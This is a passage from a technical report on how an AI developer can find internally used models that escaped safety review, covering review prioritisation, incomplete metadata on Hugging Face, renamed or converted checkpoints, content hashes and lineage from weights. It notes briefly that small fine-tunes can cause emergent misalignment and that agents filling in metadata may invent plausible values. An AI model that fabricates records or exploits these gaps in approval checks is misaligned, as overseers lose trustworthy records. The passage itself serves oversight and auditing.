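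A model's use is often the easiest factor to establish. Server logs may show how many people send requests to the model and whether it can run code or change files. A coding agent with access to the company's training software should rank far above a model that one researcher is testing on an isolated machine. Safeguards should also affect the ranking. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts a publicly released model as an internal-use concern if staff have a version with weaker safety filters or wider access, so a flagged model should not rank lower merely because its weights appear to match a released model's.

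Capability is harder to judge, because an unmatched model may have no test results. Investigators can roughly estimate its parameter count from the file size and run a few short tests. Any sign that it is more capable than the approved models should raise its priority for review. The same guide recommends a new risk report whenever a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and the developer could use such a model for weeks or months before the public sees it.

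When a model has no test results, the compute used to train it can help reviewers prioritize it. A long training run in the scheduler's log suggests a more capable model. But low compute doesn't show that a model is safe, because a small fine-tuning run can be enough to cause emergent misalignment. A lightly fine-tuned model with hundreds of users should therefore stay near the top of the review list.

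These factors can be combined into a rough score:

priority = P(unreviewed) × harm if unreviewed ÷ time needed to check.

Suppose "assistant-new", a coding agent with 400 users, has a 20% chance of being unreviewed, while a small program for sorting support tickets has a 60% chance. The developer should still check "assistant-new" first if both checks take equally long and an unreviewed coding agent could do more than three times as much harm as an unreviewed ticket sorter. If the records lack a value, investigators should assume a high one. Otherwise, the engineers who record the least will have their models checked last.

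The developer could sensibly reserve perhaps 30 of the 300 monthly checks for flags chosen at random. At the 5% success rate in the example, these would find only one or two unreviewed models a month. After a year, the developer would have checked 360 random flags and found about 19 unreviewed models, enough to estimate roughly how often its flags are right.

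## How incomplete metadata weakens the records

In the previous section's main example, we assumed that 30% of reviewed models had a lineage gap. The value of a gap as evidence depends heavily on that percentage. The best public measurements come from Hugging Face, a website where companies, researchers and hobbyists publish models. Uploaders can, but don't have to, name a model's parent in a tag called base_model, list its training data in another tag, and describe it in a model card, the document on the model's page.

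### Measured rates on Hugging Face

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) uses metadata collected for all 1,922,385 models on the site in August 2025. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It uses a program from OWASP, a software security organisation, to turn each model's page into an AI bill of materials, which is a structured list of the model's components, origins and licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the tags and model cards of 1.86 million models.

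| Information | Models examined | Share that have it | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent model | All | 29.6% | Jewitt and colleagues |
| Training dataset | All | 7.1% | Jewitt and colleagues |
| Training dataset | Over 100 downloads | 39.4% | Erfan and colleagues |
| Training settings | Over 100 downloads | 25.4% | Erfan and colleagues |
| Link to a code repository | Over 100 downloads | 58.7% | Erfan and colleagues |
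| Model card | All | 67.0% | Laufer and colleagues |

The first row matters most for approvals. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) also found that fewer than 30% of models name a parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites it as finding that over 60% of models document no parent, but in the original that figure is the share with no model card. The true rate of missing parent records is below 70.4%, because some models, like B, have no parent. The tag doesn't distinguish "none" from "not recorded", so the exact rate is unknown.

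Even models that name a parent often lack a record of how their makers derived them from it. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models and found no stated method, such as fine-tuning, quantization or merging, for more than half of them. The share is probably higher across the whole site, because the study excluded models with no task label or no readable configuration file, and those models had far fewer downloads on average.

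These studies' results partly reflect the tools they used. Erfan and colleagues found no evaluation metric in any of their 97,940 bills of materials, although some uploaders do report accuracy (fewer than 15%, according to Horwitz and colleagues). The OWASP program probably failed to extract it. The four fields that the format requires, which include a format version and a serial number, were always present, most likely because the program writes them itself.

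Estimates of the share of models without a model card conflict. Horwitz and colleagues put it at over 60% in one place and over 50% in another, while Laufer and colleagues put it at 33%. Different definitions of a card may explain part of the gap, since Laufer and colleagues counted cards as short as 11 characters. They also found phrases such as "automatically generated" in the cards of about 30% of derived models.

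Older studies found similar gaps. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 21,902 of 55,280 models (40%) had a card with any text in July 2022. A 2023 study by Jiang and colleagues, cited by Cesarano and Monperrus, found that records of origin on the site were widely incomplete and that few had a cryptographic signature. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), which analysed 32,111 model cards, found that most models with substantial downloads had one, though some cards were much more informative than others. The contrast was sharper for datasets. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) found that every suggested section was filled in for 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but for only 7.9% of those with no downloads.

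Gaps also tend to occur together. Among the models Erfan and colleagues studied, 65% of those with a link to a research paper listed a dataset, compared with 35% of those without a link. Models with no recorded relatives were much more likely to lack a card. Someone investigating a model with no recorded parent, dataset or card should therefore not treat these gaps as three independent warnings, because one careless upload can explain them all.

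### A measured rate in the base-rate formula

The earlier example had 10,000 models in gated use, of which 200 were unreviewed, and 80% of the unreviewed models had a gap. Suppose reviewed models lacked a recorded parent as often as models on Hugging Face do, so that *f* is 70.4% instead of 30%. The developer would then flag 160 unreviewed models and 6,899 reviewed ones, and

P(unreviewed | gap) = 160 / 7,059 ≈ 2.3%.

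Picking models at random would find an unreviewed one 2% of the time, so the flag helps very little. At half an hour per check, staff would spend 22 hours finding each unreviewed model with the flag, compared with 25 hours by choosing at random.

Even if every unreviewed model had a gap, only 2.8% of flags would be correct. If half the blanks on Hugging Face belong to models that have no parent, *f* falls to about 35% and 4.5% of flags are correct, which is close to the result in the original example.

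### How far the figures apply to companies

A company's internal records could be much better than its public pages, because developers have reasons not to publish everything they record. Cesarano and Monperrus mention data licences that forbid disclosure, trade secrets and fear of legal liability. Also, many uploaders are individuals with no registry or metadata store. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found that model cards from companies tended to contain more of the recommended information than those on Hugging Face.

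There are also reasons to expect a company's internal records to be worse. People chose to publish the models on Hugging Face, whereas a company's storage is full of checkpoints that nobody meant to share. Large organisations don't always document their work well, either. Jewitt and colleagues checked whether models and datasets with common open-source licences included the licence text and copyright notice that those licences require. Among major organisations on Hugging Face, 1.5% of these artifacts had both, compared with 3.2% of models and 2.3% of datasets overall.

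Erfan and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to company registries. Audits inside organisations have found many problems, such as errors in nearly half the active entries of the IRS's AI inventory, but that inventory is a list of AI uses and is not much like a lineage graph.

In a case from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *SetGo* (Wilkinson, Shpilker and Brewer, 2026) examined the metadata that the REDI pipeline produces when it prepares scientific data for AI training. The records for a climate dataset and a protein dataset both lacked a permanent identifier, a machine-readable licence and a provenance record. Another program, Flowcept, tracks REDI's processing steps in detail, so some of the missing history may have existed there. A reviewer at an AI company could have the same problem if the training cluster has a complete log but the registry entry is blank.

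### Why records go missing

The simplest cause of incomplete metadata is that people skip optional fields. Hugging Face once organised volunteers to fill in missing metadata by hand. Public uploaders have some incentive to document their work, because it may bring more downloads, but engineers filling in an internal registry do not. *What's documented in AI?* reports that adding detailed cards to 42 popular models with little or no documentation was moderately correlated with increased weekly downloads.

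Records can have gaps even when the engineer means well, because code never declares its inputs or a script crashes before its last logging call. Resumed jobs cause a subtler problem. Suppose the job that makes R fails after three weeks, and an engineer restarts it from the latest intermediate checkpoint under a new run identifier. The new run finishes a week later. If nobody registered that checkpoint, the new run's input has no recorded history, so R's lineage covers only the last week, although the tracker contains the first three weeks under a different run.

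Datasets can change while their names and paths stay the same. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a data vendor that alters its cleaning procedure without announcing a new version. The next training job reads different data, but its record looks identical to the previous job's. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS address this by giving each state of a dataset its own permanent reference, but the training job has to record that reference and not just the path.

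Deletion removes records that were once complete. A team clearing out failed runs to save space may delete the run that made S, because S was never deployed. The file for S, which is R's parent, then has no recorded origin.

Notebooks, in which a researcher runs short blocks of code in any order, are difficult to record accurately. A researcher might load one dataset, train on it, then edit the loading block to name another dataset and save the notebook. The saved code would then name a dataset the model wasn't trained on, and a registry link to the notebook would mislead anyone who followed it.

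Records also lose information when a model passes from one developer to another. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. Jewitt and colleagues traced copyright notices from datasets to models and then to applications, starting only from sources that had proper notices. Only 27.6% of models kept the dataset's notice, and 5.8% of applications kept the model's.

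Records can also be wrong when AI agents start training jobs. The W3C's format lets a record name either a person or a piece of software as the responsible party. But if an agent uses an engineer's login, an ordinary tracker will name the engineer, who may not know which of several attempts produced the checkpoint. A developer could give each agent its own account and record who assigned the task. Agents that fill in metadata might also invent plausible values, so SetGo, which can run through a coding agent, asks a person to confirm identifiers, licences and data sources.

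### Tracing the descendants of LAION-5B

Missing links became a problem when the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse material in the image dataset LAION-5B in 2023. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, developers had used the dataset for Stable Diffusion and many derived image generators, and nobody could list them all.

At the rates above, a search of the tags would miss most models trained directly on a contaminated dataset. If there were 1,000 such models on Hugging Face, and their uploaders named datasets as often as uploaders generally do, the search would find 71 of them.

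Indirect descendants are harder still, because every link on the way has to be there. If developers record each link with probability *q*, independently of the others, a forward trace along a single route of *n* links reaches the end with probability

*qⁿ*.

A chain from a dataset to a generator, then a fine-tuned version, then a quantized copy has three links. If 90% of links are recorded, a trace from the dataset reaches the copy 73% of the time. Over ten links it succeeds only 35% of the time, and some of the model families that Laufer and colleagues mapped are nearly 40 generations deep. Recording 99% of links would raise the ten-link figure to 90%. A developer that needs to withdraw approvals after finding a bad dataset should therefore aim for a very low rate of missing links, even if each gap seems unimportant when it occurs.

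### Complete records can still be wrong

A registry's completeness is the share of its fields that are filled in, and its accuracy is the share of those entries that are correct. Multiplying the two gives the share of all fields that are correct, which is 76% for a registry that is 95% complete and 80% accurate.

Erfan and colleagues found a description in 99.99% of their bills of materials for Hugging Face models, but only 211 of the 97,940 (0.22%) had more than placeholder text. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024) found a recognised model type, such as BERT or Llama, for 103,092 of 239,422 models. The others had values such as a null, the model's own name or its owner's name in that field.

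Some false values look normal. Hugging Face began recording creation dates on March 2, 2022, and gave every older model that date. The field is complete, but it doesn't show which of two older models came first. A company that moves its old checkpoints into a new registry could easily do the same, and an approval might then appear to predate the model it covers.

For approvals, recording the wrong parent is usually more dangerous than recording none. A model can inherit the wrong parent's approval without anyone noticing, as in the earlier case of the converted R2, whereas a blank entry can prompt someone to ask about it.

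### Automatic capture, required fields and blocking

Evidence from Hugging Face supports recording metadata automatically. Nearly every record that Erfan and colleagues examined has the fields that software can fill in, such as a model's name, version and download location, while fields that a person has to fill in, such as training data and known limitations, are present in 10% to 40%. Creation dates have been accurate since the site started recording them itself.

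Heredia and colleagues argue that records are meaningful only if they cover the chain from data to deployment, and that this is easy only when one platform controls how people build, version and publish models. For a large AI developer, capturing this chain automatically would mean having the training cluster record every file a job reads, whether or not the script declares it. Doing so would not recover the history of existing checkpoints.

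Software can also guess missing values. The method of Ajibode and colleagues uses a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file to identify its architecture type, with 97.7% accuracy, and its task, with 91.3% accuracy. By predicting missing derivation methods, the researchers increased the number of chains they could trace, such as a fine-tune followed by a quantization, from 31,795 to 131,788. These predictions are useful for studying the site as a whole, but the method always produces an answer, even for an unusual model, so a field it fills in may still be wrong. A registry that stores such guesses should label them as guesses, and a gate should treat the field as missing.

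Horwitz and colleagues think that forcing people to document their models is "doomed to fail", and compare it to code documentation, which is widely recommended but rarely written. They are probably right about millions of unpaid uploaders. A company has more power over its staff because it can refuse to run undocumented models, but staff may still fill in required fields with whatever the form accepts.

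Better forms can prevent some of this. The parent field could accept only the content hash of a checkpoint already in the metadata store or, for models like B, an explicit "trained from random weights". Requiring a hash would stop people entering their own names for checkpoints, and requiring an explicit statement when there is no parent would remove the ambiguity that makes blanks on Hugging Face so hard to interpret. Dataset fields could work the same way. Jewitt and colleagues could match only 10,193 of 12,514 dataset names to a dataset on the site, partly because uploaders often left out the owner's name. Looking up each name when it was entered would have caught many of the unmatched ones.

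Blocking on missing data makes people fill in fields, but the choice of rule matters. SetGo can stop an automated pipeline until a dataset's metadata reaches a set score. One component scores each of up to 15 principles of good data management from 1 (not met) to 3 (fully met) and averages the results:

score = mean of (*sᵢ*/3).

The Oak Ridge datasets initially scored 52% to 57%, which is worse than it sounds because a dataset that met none of the principles would score 33%. A dataset can also have a high average score but lack the one field a reviewer needs. If it fully met 13 of the 14 principles assessed but had no provenance, it would score 95%. SetGo's stricter policies avoid this by requiring provenance separately, and a gate for models should also require the parent field separately.

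In one example, the score rose from 57% to 91% after a user supplied an identifier, a licence and the name of the data's source. The tool recognises identifiers by their pattern, so a false one in the right format could presumably pass. Wilkinson and colleagues do not claim that a high score establishes the quality of the metadata. A developer that blocks models with missing fields therefore also needs to check whether the values are true.

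### Auditing a sample

An auditor can estimate the records' accuracy by checking a random sample against other evidence. That evidence should come from a different source, because a registry entry and a manifest beside the weights will agree even when both are wrong if the same script wrote them. Better sources include the storage system's log of which files a job read, a comparison of content hashes, and the engineer who ran the job.

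Suppose the auditor draws 400 registry entries for models derived from a parent, and 380 of them name one. The auditor confirms 350, finds 12 that are wrong and can't check the other 18. Completeness is 95%, but only 87.5% of the models have a parent that the auditor could confirm. With a sample of *n* and a measured share *p*, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

or about 3 percentage points here. The auditor should report the 18 uncheckable entries separately, because counting them as correct would reward teams that delete their logs.

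The auditor's choice of what to compare matters as much as the number of records checked. Erfan and colleagues checked 100 of their bills of materials by hand to test whether their software had copied the scores correctly. Such a check can't reveal a record that names the wrong parent model or dataset. Sampling registry entries also can't reveal models that have no entry, so the auditor must also sample models in use and look for their records.

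If a few systems could do much more harm than the rest, the auditor can sample those more heavily and weight the results to estimate the overall rate. Coding agents with access to training software would be an obvious group to oversample.

The earlier example also suggests how large an audit has to be. In that example, a flag was more likely right than wrong only if fewer than about 1.6% of reviewed models had gaps. If auditors find no gaps in a random sample of *n* reviewed models, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1.6%, they would need to check about 190 models if they found no gaps, or about 300 if they found one.

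## Renamed, converted and exported checkpoints

An auditor checking a registry entry has to know which file it describes. The file's name, which most people check first, is weak evidence because whoever saves a checkpoint can call it anything, and renaming it doesn't change the weights. The same weights can therefore appear under several names, and one name can refer to different weights at different times.

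A content hash avoids both problems as long as the file doesn't change. But many routine operations change the file, even when the model behaves almost as before.

### One name, different weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) counted ten documented releases behind that name over nineteen months. Customers who read the release notes could follow the changes, but their own logs would contain the same name throughout.

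Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models online. All nine had dated or numbered names for specific versions. Only two published a central list of the versions that their aliases, names that can be switched from one version to another, currently referred to. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports safety results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers can request a dated version such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not specify which dated version was tested.

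A model's behaviour can change a lot while its name stays the same. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) treats reliance on a name whose underlying model can change as a flaw in a program, because the program's behaviour can change without any edit to its code. It proposes requesting a fixed version and logging that version with every run.

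Training systems also use names that point to different weights over time. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a system for copying weights between machines during reinforcement learning, in which every training step produces a new numbered version. A program can request a version by number or request "latest". The second option is sensible for a training job, which usually needs the latest weights. But if an engineer exports "latest" and logs only that word, nobody can tell a day later which weights the engineer exported.

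A name may also cover several levels of precision. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that host other developers' models, and only Together AI disclosed the precision of each one. It served OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq, another host, served the same model at an undisclosed precision. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that engineers often quantize or convert a model shortly before serving it and keep the original's name. If the imaginary developer did this, R and Q would share a name, although R's approval might not cover Q. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) warns security researchers that such ambiguity can make it impossible to tell which model an earlier study tested.

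Open weights are easier to keep at a fixed version, since a user can store a copy that nobody else can alter. However, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that the publisher can update the public version or make it unavailable. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) gives the example of AraBERT, an Arabic language model. Its developers made a fix in their source repository on March 12, 2020, but the weights on Hugging Face did not change until July 7. Nothing on the model's page shows whether the new weights include the fix.

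### What people put in names

Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) measured how much information model names on Hugging Face contain. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, they collected 52,227 language models whose original base model they could identify. They sorted a sample of 384 names by hand and found 148 different patterns. The most common, used for 18% of the sample, was a single word that the uploader had made up.

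A script found version numbers in only 3,471 of the 52,227 names (6.6%). It looked for a "v" followed by a digit, so it missed names like ggml-vicuna-7b-1.1, but version numbers were about as rare in the sample sorted by hand. Those that did exist were not very informative, since Ajibode and colleagues found no significant difference between the kinds of change behind major versions, such as v2, and minor ones, such as v1.1.

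They also compared file hashes to see how often the weights had changed. Weight files accounted for 524,419 of about 1.28 million file changes, or 40.9%. Even if every version number in a name marked a new set of weights, names would reflect fewer than 1% of those changes. Some of the changes were probably automatic uploads during training that nobody meant as releases, but a user who downloads a model by name normally gets the newest files, whether or not the uploader considered them finished.

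In *I see models being a whole other thing*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2023) surveyed 108 Hugging Face users about what a model's name should contain. They then used a language model to analyse the names of 14,296 models with more than 50 downloads.

| Part of the name | Users who want it | Names that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (the model's basic design, such as BERT) | 64% | About 85% |
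| Task | 53% | 32% |
| Version | 48% | 11% |
| Number of parameters | 43% | 12% |

The most common part of a model's name is the least useful for finding its approval. S, R and R2 have the same architecture and number of parameters, because further training changes neither. A version number would help tell them apart, but only about one name in nine has one.

Jiang and colleagues also asked how users notice a wrong name. Of the 52 who answered, 36 read the model's metadata and 24 inspect the model itself, for instance by running it or checking how much memory it needs. Metadata is often missing, as the previous section showed, and can also be wrong. NVIDIA's engineers once listed the wrong architecture for Parakeet, a speech recognition model with about 15,000 downloads a month, and users lost time working out why it would not load properly.

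The same researchers built a program that predicts a model's type from the structure of its layers and compares the prediction with the label. It identified the broad type correctly more than 90% of the time, but the exact architecture only 72% of the time. Such a program could detect a BERT model labeled as Llama, but not R2 under R's name, because R and R2 have the same layer structure.

A company can impose better names than a public website can. A rule might require each name to include the project, date and training step, as in assistant-rl-2026-11-03-step-4000. This would make honest mistakes rarer, but a quantized copy would still have its parent's name unless somebody remembered to change it.

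### Names that change hands

A model's address on Hugging Face combines the publisher's name with the model's name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, reported that someone else could take over a publisher's name after the original account was gone. A system that fetched a model by name alone could then receive a different model without any change to its settings.

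Saraf and Balassiano confirmed the problem with test models on Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, and found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names at risk. They informed both companies and Hugging Face. Google now scans daily for models whose publisher no longer exists and stops customers from deploying them through its platform. The researchers advise users to request a specific commit (a fixed state of the model's files) instead of the newest version, and to keep a checked copy of important models in storage they control.

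A name inside a company can be reassigned to a different model without any attacker. Suppose a team stores R at search-team/assistant. The company later dissolves the team and gives the folder to another team, which saves its own model there under the same name. A script that loads search-team/assistant still runs, but it now loads a model that the old approval does not cover. A gate that compares content hashes would block the new file.

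### How hashes behave in the example family

A common choice of hash is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Computers store a file's name separately from its contents, so renaming or moving R leaves its hash unchanged. Other operations produce a new hash, as in this list with invented values:

```
R   assistant-v1.safetensors       a94b...
R   assistant-new.safetensors      a94b...   renamed
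C   assistant-v1.gguf              3f07...   new format, same precision
Q   assistant-v1-small.gguf        7c1e...   lower precision
L   assistant-v1-team.safetensors  d852...   adapter merged into the weights
```

The first two files are certainly the same model. The other three hashes have no visible connection to R's, although C contains the same numbers as R in a different arrangement. L has its own hash here only because an engineer merged the adapter into the weights.

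Splitting a file has the same effect as changing its format. Large checkpoints consist of many files, and an engineer who saves R again as 200 files instead of 100 gets 200 new hashes for the same weights.

Hashing each tensor separately avoids much of this. A tensor is a named array of numbers, such as a weight matrix in one layer. The llama.cpp project's *gguf-hash* tool computes a hash for the whole model and one for each tensor, so engineers can confirm that the weights are unchanged after someone edits the descriptive text at the start of the file.

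Tensor hashes can also reveal a partial match. Suppose R has 1,000 tensors and the adapter in L changes 320 of them. After the merge, the other 680 have the same hashes as in R. If R's reinforcement learning changed every tensor, none of the 680 would match S, so L must descend from R or from another checkpoint that shares those tensors. Quantization often leaves a few small tensors at their original precision, and these can provide similar evidence of Q's ancestry. A partial match is good evidence of ancestry, but a gate should require every tensor to match before it treats two checkpoints as the same.

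A manifest of hashes is a small file that lists the hash of every part of a checkpoint. For a derived checkpoint, it can also include the parents' hashes. The table shows whether each of the three methods can still connect a changed copy to R.

| Change to R | Whole-file hash | Hash per tensor | Manifest of hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming or moving it | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Editing text at the start of the file | Fails | Matches | Needs a new entry |
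| Splitting it into more files | Fails | Matches, unless the split cuts through tensors | Needs a new entry |
| Changing format at the same precision | Fails | Usually matches | Needs a new entry |
| Merging an adapter | Fails | Matches for tensors the adapter did not change | Needs a new entry |
| Lowering precision | Fails | Matches only for tensors left at full precision | Needs a new entry |

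Tensor hashes usually match after a change of format, but some converters reorder the rows of a matrix or join several matrices into one. The hashing program has to undo these changes before it computes the hashes. A manifest can connect R to any copy, however different, but only if whoever makes the copy adds an entry for it at the time.

A developer that wants a single identifier for all of R's weights can hash the list of tensor hashes:

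*H* = hash of the sorted list of (*tᵢ*, *dᵢ*, *sᵢ*, hash(*vᵢ*)),

where *tᵢ* is the name of tensor *i*, *dᵢ* its number type, *sᵢ* its shape and *vᵢ* its values. Including the names means that swapping two layers of the same shape changes *H*, as it should, since the result would be a different model. Leaving out the file names means that splitting the checkpoint differently has no effect. Formats often use different tensor names, so the developer also needs a table that translates between them.

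*H* covers only the weights. A model's behavior also depends on the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the template that separates the user's words from the model's, so the manifest should include hashes of both.

The length of the hash matters when there are many tensors. With *n* different items and hashes of *b* bits, the chance that at least two items share a hash by accident is roughly

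*n*² / 2^(*b*+1).

A million checkpoints with 1,000 different tensors each have a billion tensor hashes. The chance of an accidental match among them is about 2.7% with 64-bit hashes and 4 in 10⁶⁰ with 256-bit hashes. By default, *gguf-hash* uses a 64-bit method, which is fast and adequate for detecting a damaged download. Approvals need a stronger hash, partly because such methods are not designed to resist deliberate forgery. Debian's *llama-gguf-hash* (2026), a manual page for the same tool, lists options for using SHA-256 and for checking a model against a manifest.

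Some services already identify models by hash. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, one of the seven hosts, gives each deployment a content hash and keeps older versions available. A tester who writes down the hash can find the same version later.

### An ad hoc export, step by step

An ad hoc export is a copy or conversion of a model made outside the recorded pipeline. Most are probably as ordinary as the following example. An engineer at the imaginary developer wonders whether R would still write decent code on a single GPU. She copies R to a scratch disk (shared temporary storage), converts it to a 4-bit format with a free tool, and saves the result as r-small. The next day a colleague serves it from a spare machine, tests it on 500 coding problems, and writes "R small: 71%" in a shared document.

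Neither thinks of this as making a new model. Testing would not normally need approval, so they may not have broken any rule. But the records are now missing several links. The right-hand column of the table refers to the four lists from the search for unreviewed models: checkpoints in storage, loaded models, job outputs and registry entries.

| Step | Link that breaks | List that could still reveal it |
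|---|---|---|
| The engineer copies R | None, because the copy has R's hash | Checkpoints in storage, if the search includes scratch disks |
| She converts the copy | From R to r-small | Checkpoints in storage; job outputs, if the conversion ran through the scheduler |
| Her colleague starts a server | From a registry entry to the running model | Loaded models, from the loading software's log or a scan of machines |
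| He writes down the score | From the score to the weights that produced it | Loaded models, if the evaluation program logged a hash |
| The scratch disk deletes old files | From the remaining records to the file itself | Loaded models, if the log has the hash |

The registry would not reveal r-small at any step, because nobody registered it. The best evidence is the hash in the loading log, which remains after the file is gone. But that hash matches nothing else, so it shows only that somebody loaded an unknown file.

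If the test goes well, the colleague might leave the server running and tell a few people about it, and within a month 30 engineers could be using it as a coding assistant. This use requires approval. Under the mixed rule suggested earlier, a 4-bit copy of R first needs a short set of safety tests, which nobody has run, so r-small is now an unreviewed model. A reviewer who finds the score "R small: 71%" may also mistake it for a result of Q, the quantized copy that the developer did record, even though the two copies might use different 4-bit methods.

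Careful researchers can leave similar gaps. *ContextEcho* (2026) is a study of how coding assistants behave in long sessions. For its runs of the open model Qwen3-32B, the team recorded the server software version, the type and number of GPUs, the precision and the text generation settings, but noted that it had not pinned the revision of the weights when downloading them. If the publisher had changed the files, a reader could not tell from this record which version the team tested. A hash of the downloaded files would have let readers identify the version.

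### Recording a conversion and repeating it

The simplest fix is for the developer to provide a command that converts a checkpoint and records the input, output and settings in the metadata store. The command has to be at least as convenient as the free tool, or engineers in a hurry will keep using the free tool. In the example, the engineer would still have typed one command, and r-small would have had an edge back to R.

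The command should also write a manifest next to the new file:

```
checkpoint   r-small.gguf             sha256 58ea...
parent       R                        sha256 a94b...
tokenizer    tokenizer.json           sha256 19d6...
template     chat-template.txt        sha256 c0b8...
tool         quantizer 3.1, 4-bit     settings sha256 5d02...
job          execution 118
```

If the colleague copies the whole directory to another machine, the history goes with it. The loading software can also recompute the first hash to detect whether somebody has replaced the weights but left the old manifest in place. The manifest is less help when people copy only the weights, so the metadata store needs the same information.

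For exports that already exist, an engineer can repeat the conversion from R, as suggested earlier for Q, and compare the hash of the result with that of r-small. This works only if the tool gives the same output every time. Cesarano and Monperrus say that format conversion usually does, but they did not test this, so the developer should first run its own converter twice on the same input. Some tools write the date into the file, which changes the whole-file hash but not the tensor hashes. Methods such as AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to decide how to round the weights, so the engineer needs the same text. Running these methods on a GPU may also introduce small differences.

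If nobody remembers how they made the file, the engineer has to try each combination of source checkpoint, format and tool version. Suppose there are three approved checkpoints, four possible formats and three versions of the tool. She would need 36 conversions, or 12 hours of computing at 20 minutes each. Reading the format from the file itself reduces this to nine conversions and three hours. If the conversion method rounds each tensor separately, she can convert a single tensor from each candidate, which takes seconds, and run the full conversion only for the one that matches.

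If converting R produces exactly the bytes in r-small, that is very strong evidence that r-small came from R, and the developer can treat it as the output of a recorded conversion. How the file was actually made hardly matters, because identical weights will behave identically in the same software. The developer can add the missing job to the graph, with a note that somebody reconstructed it later, and then apply its usual rule for 4-bit copies.

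The absence of a match is much weaker evidence. The engineer may have used the wrong settings or an old version of the tool, or the file may really come from R2. She should record the parent as unknown and not assume anyone has hidden something.

These repairs could make the search for unreviewed models much more accurate. In the earlier example, the search correctly flagged 160 unreviewed models. Suppose its only false flags are 490 converted copies already covered by an approval. Then 160 of 650 flags, or about 25%, are correct. If comparing tensor hashes and rerunning conversions identifies 400 of those copies, 160 of the remaining 250 flags, or 64%, are correct. Most of this work could run automatically before anyone interviews an engineer.

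### What a matching hash does not prove

If a server loads a file whose hash matches the one in R's approval, the file is R. The hash would still match if the training team had used the wrong dataset, or if R's real parent were a checkpoint other than S. As Cesarano and Monperrus stress, no one can tell from a hash how a checkpoint was made. If reviewers approved R because they believed its training data excluded certain material, they can't use the hash to check whether they were right.

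Repeating a conversion can establish that r-small came from R, but the developer learns nothing more about how R came from S.

A matching hash also covers only part of the system people use. Abraham and Bucknall list changes a company can make without altering the weights, including new system prompts (standing instructions to the model), safety filters, search tools and rules for routing requests between models. An approval that depends on a particular safety filter has to name the filter as well as the weights. Customers who see only a server's answers have no file to hash, so they can't use this method to check which model produced the answers.

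Hashes show whether two files are identical, but not how similar they are. If an engineer trains R for one more step, the new checkpoint may behave almost exactly like R, yet its hash will be no closer to R's than the hash of another company's model. Its tensor hashes would probably all differ too, and a reviewer couldn't reproduce the file by repeating a conversion, because there was none. To find out whether such a checkpoint came from R, the reviewer has to compare the weights themselves.

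## Inferring a model's parents from its weights

Content hashes can't link R to a checkpoint that someone made by training R a little further, but comparing the two files' weights number by number would show that they are nearly the same. Researchers have developed several such comparisons, mostly to settle disputes about copying or to map the undocumented models on Hugging Face. A developer could use them on a model like "assistant-new", which has no recorded parent.

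### Why related weights stay close

Pretraining starts from random weights. Two models that start from different random weights end up with unrelated numbers at any given position, even if they share an architecture and a dataset. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes each of them only slightly. Here are four weights from the same positions in R, R2 and X, an unrelated model with the same architecture (the values are invented):

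```
R     0.020   -0.031    0.012    0.045
R2    0.021   -0.030    0.012    0.043
X    -0.018    0.009    0.037   -0.026
```

The usual distance is the square root of the summed squared differences:

*d*(R, R2) = √(0.001² + 0.001² + 0² + 0.002²) ≈ 0.0024

*d*(R, X) = √(0.038² + 0.040² + 0.025² + 0.071²) ≈ 0.0933

X is almost forty times as far from R as R2 is.

The gap between related and unrelated models is sometimes narrower. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* that the weights of base models typically have a standard deviation *σ* between 0.015 and 0.05, while the changes from fine-tuning have a standard deviation *δ* of up to 0.02. Over *n* weights, a fine-tuned model is about *δ*√*n* from its parent, and an unrelated model is about *σ*√(2*n*) from that parent. If *σ* is 0.02, the unrelated model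 is about 28 times as far from the parent as the fine-tuned model when *δ* is 0.001, but only 1.4 times as far when *δ* is 0.02.

Cosine similarity works better for heavily trained models. It is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. If the changes are independent of the original weights, a *δ* of 0.02 lowers the similarity to the parent only to about 0.71. For an unrelated model with ten billion weights, the similarity would rarely be more than a few hundred-thousandths from zero.

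### Recovering a family tree

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) used distances between models' weights to reconstruct whole families. The method takes the weights of models with the same architecture. The user also has to specify how many separate families there are and whether each model's latest training was broad, like pretraining, or narrow, like most fine-tuning.

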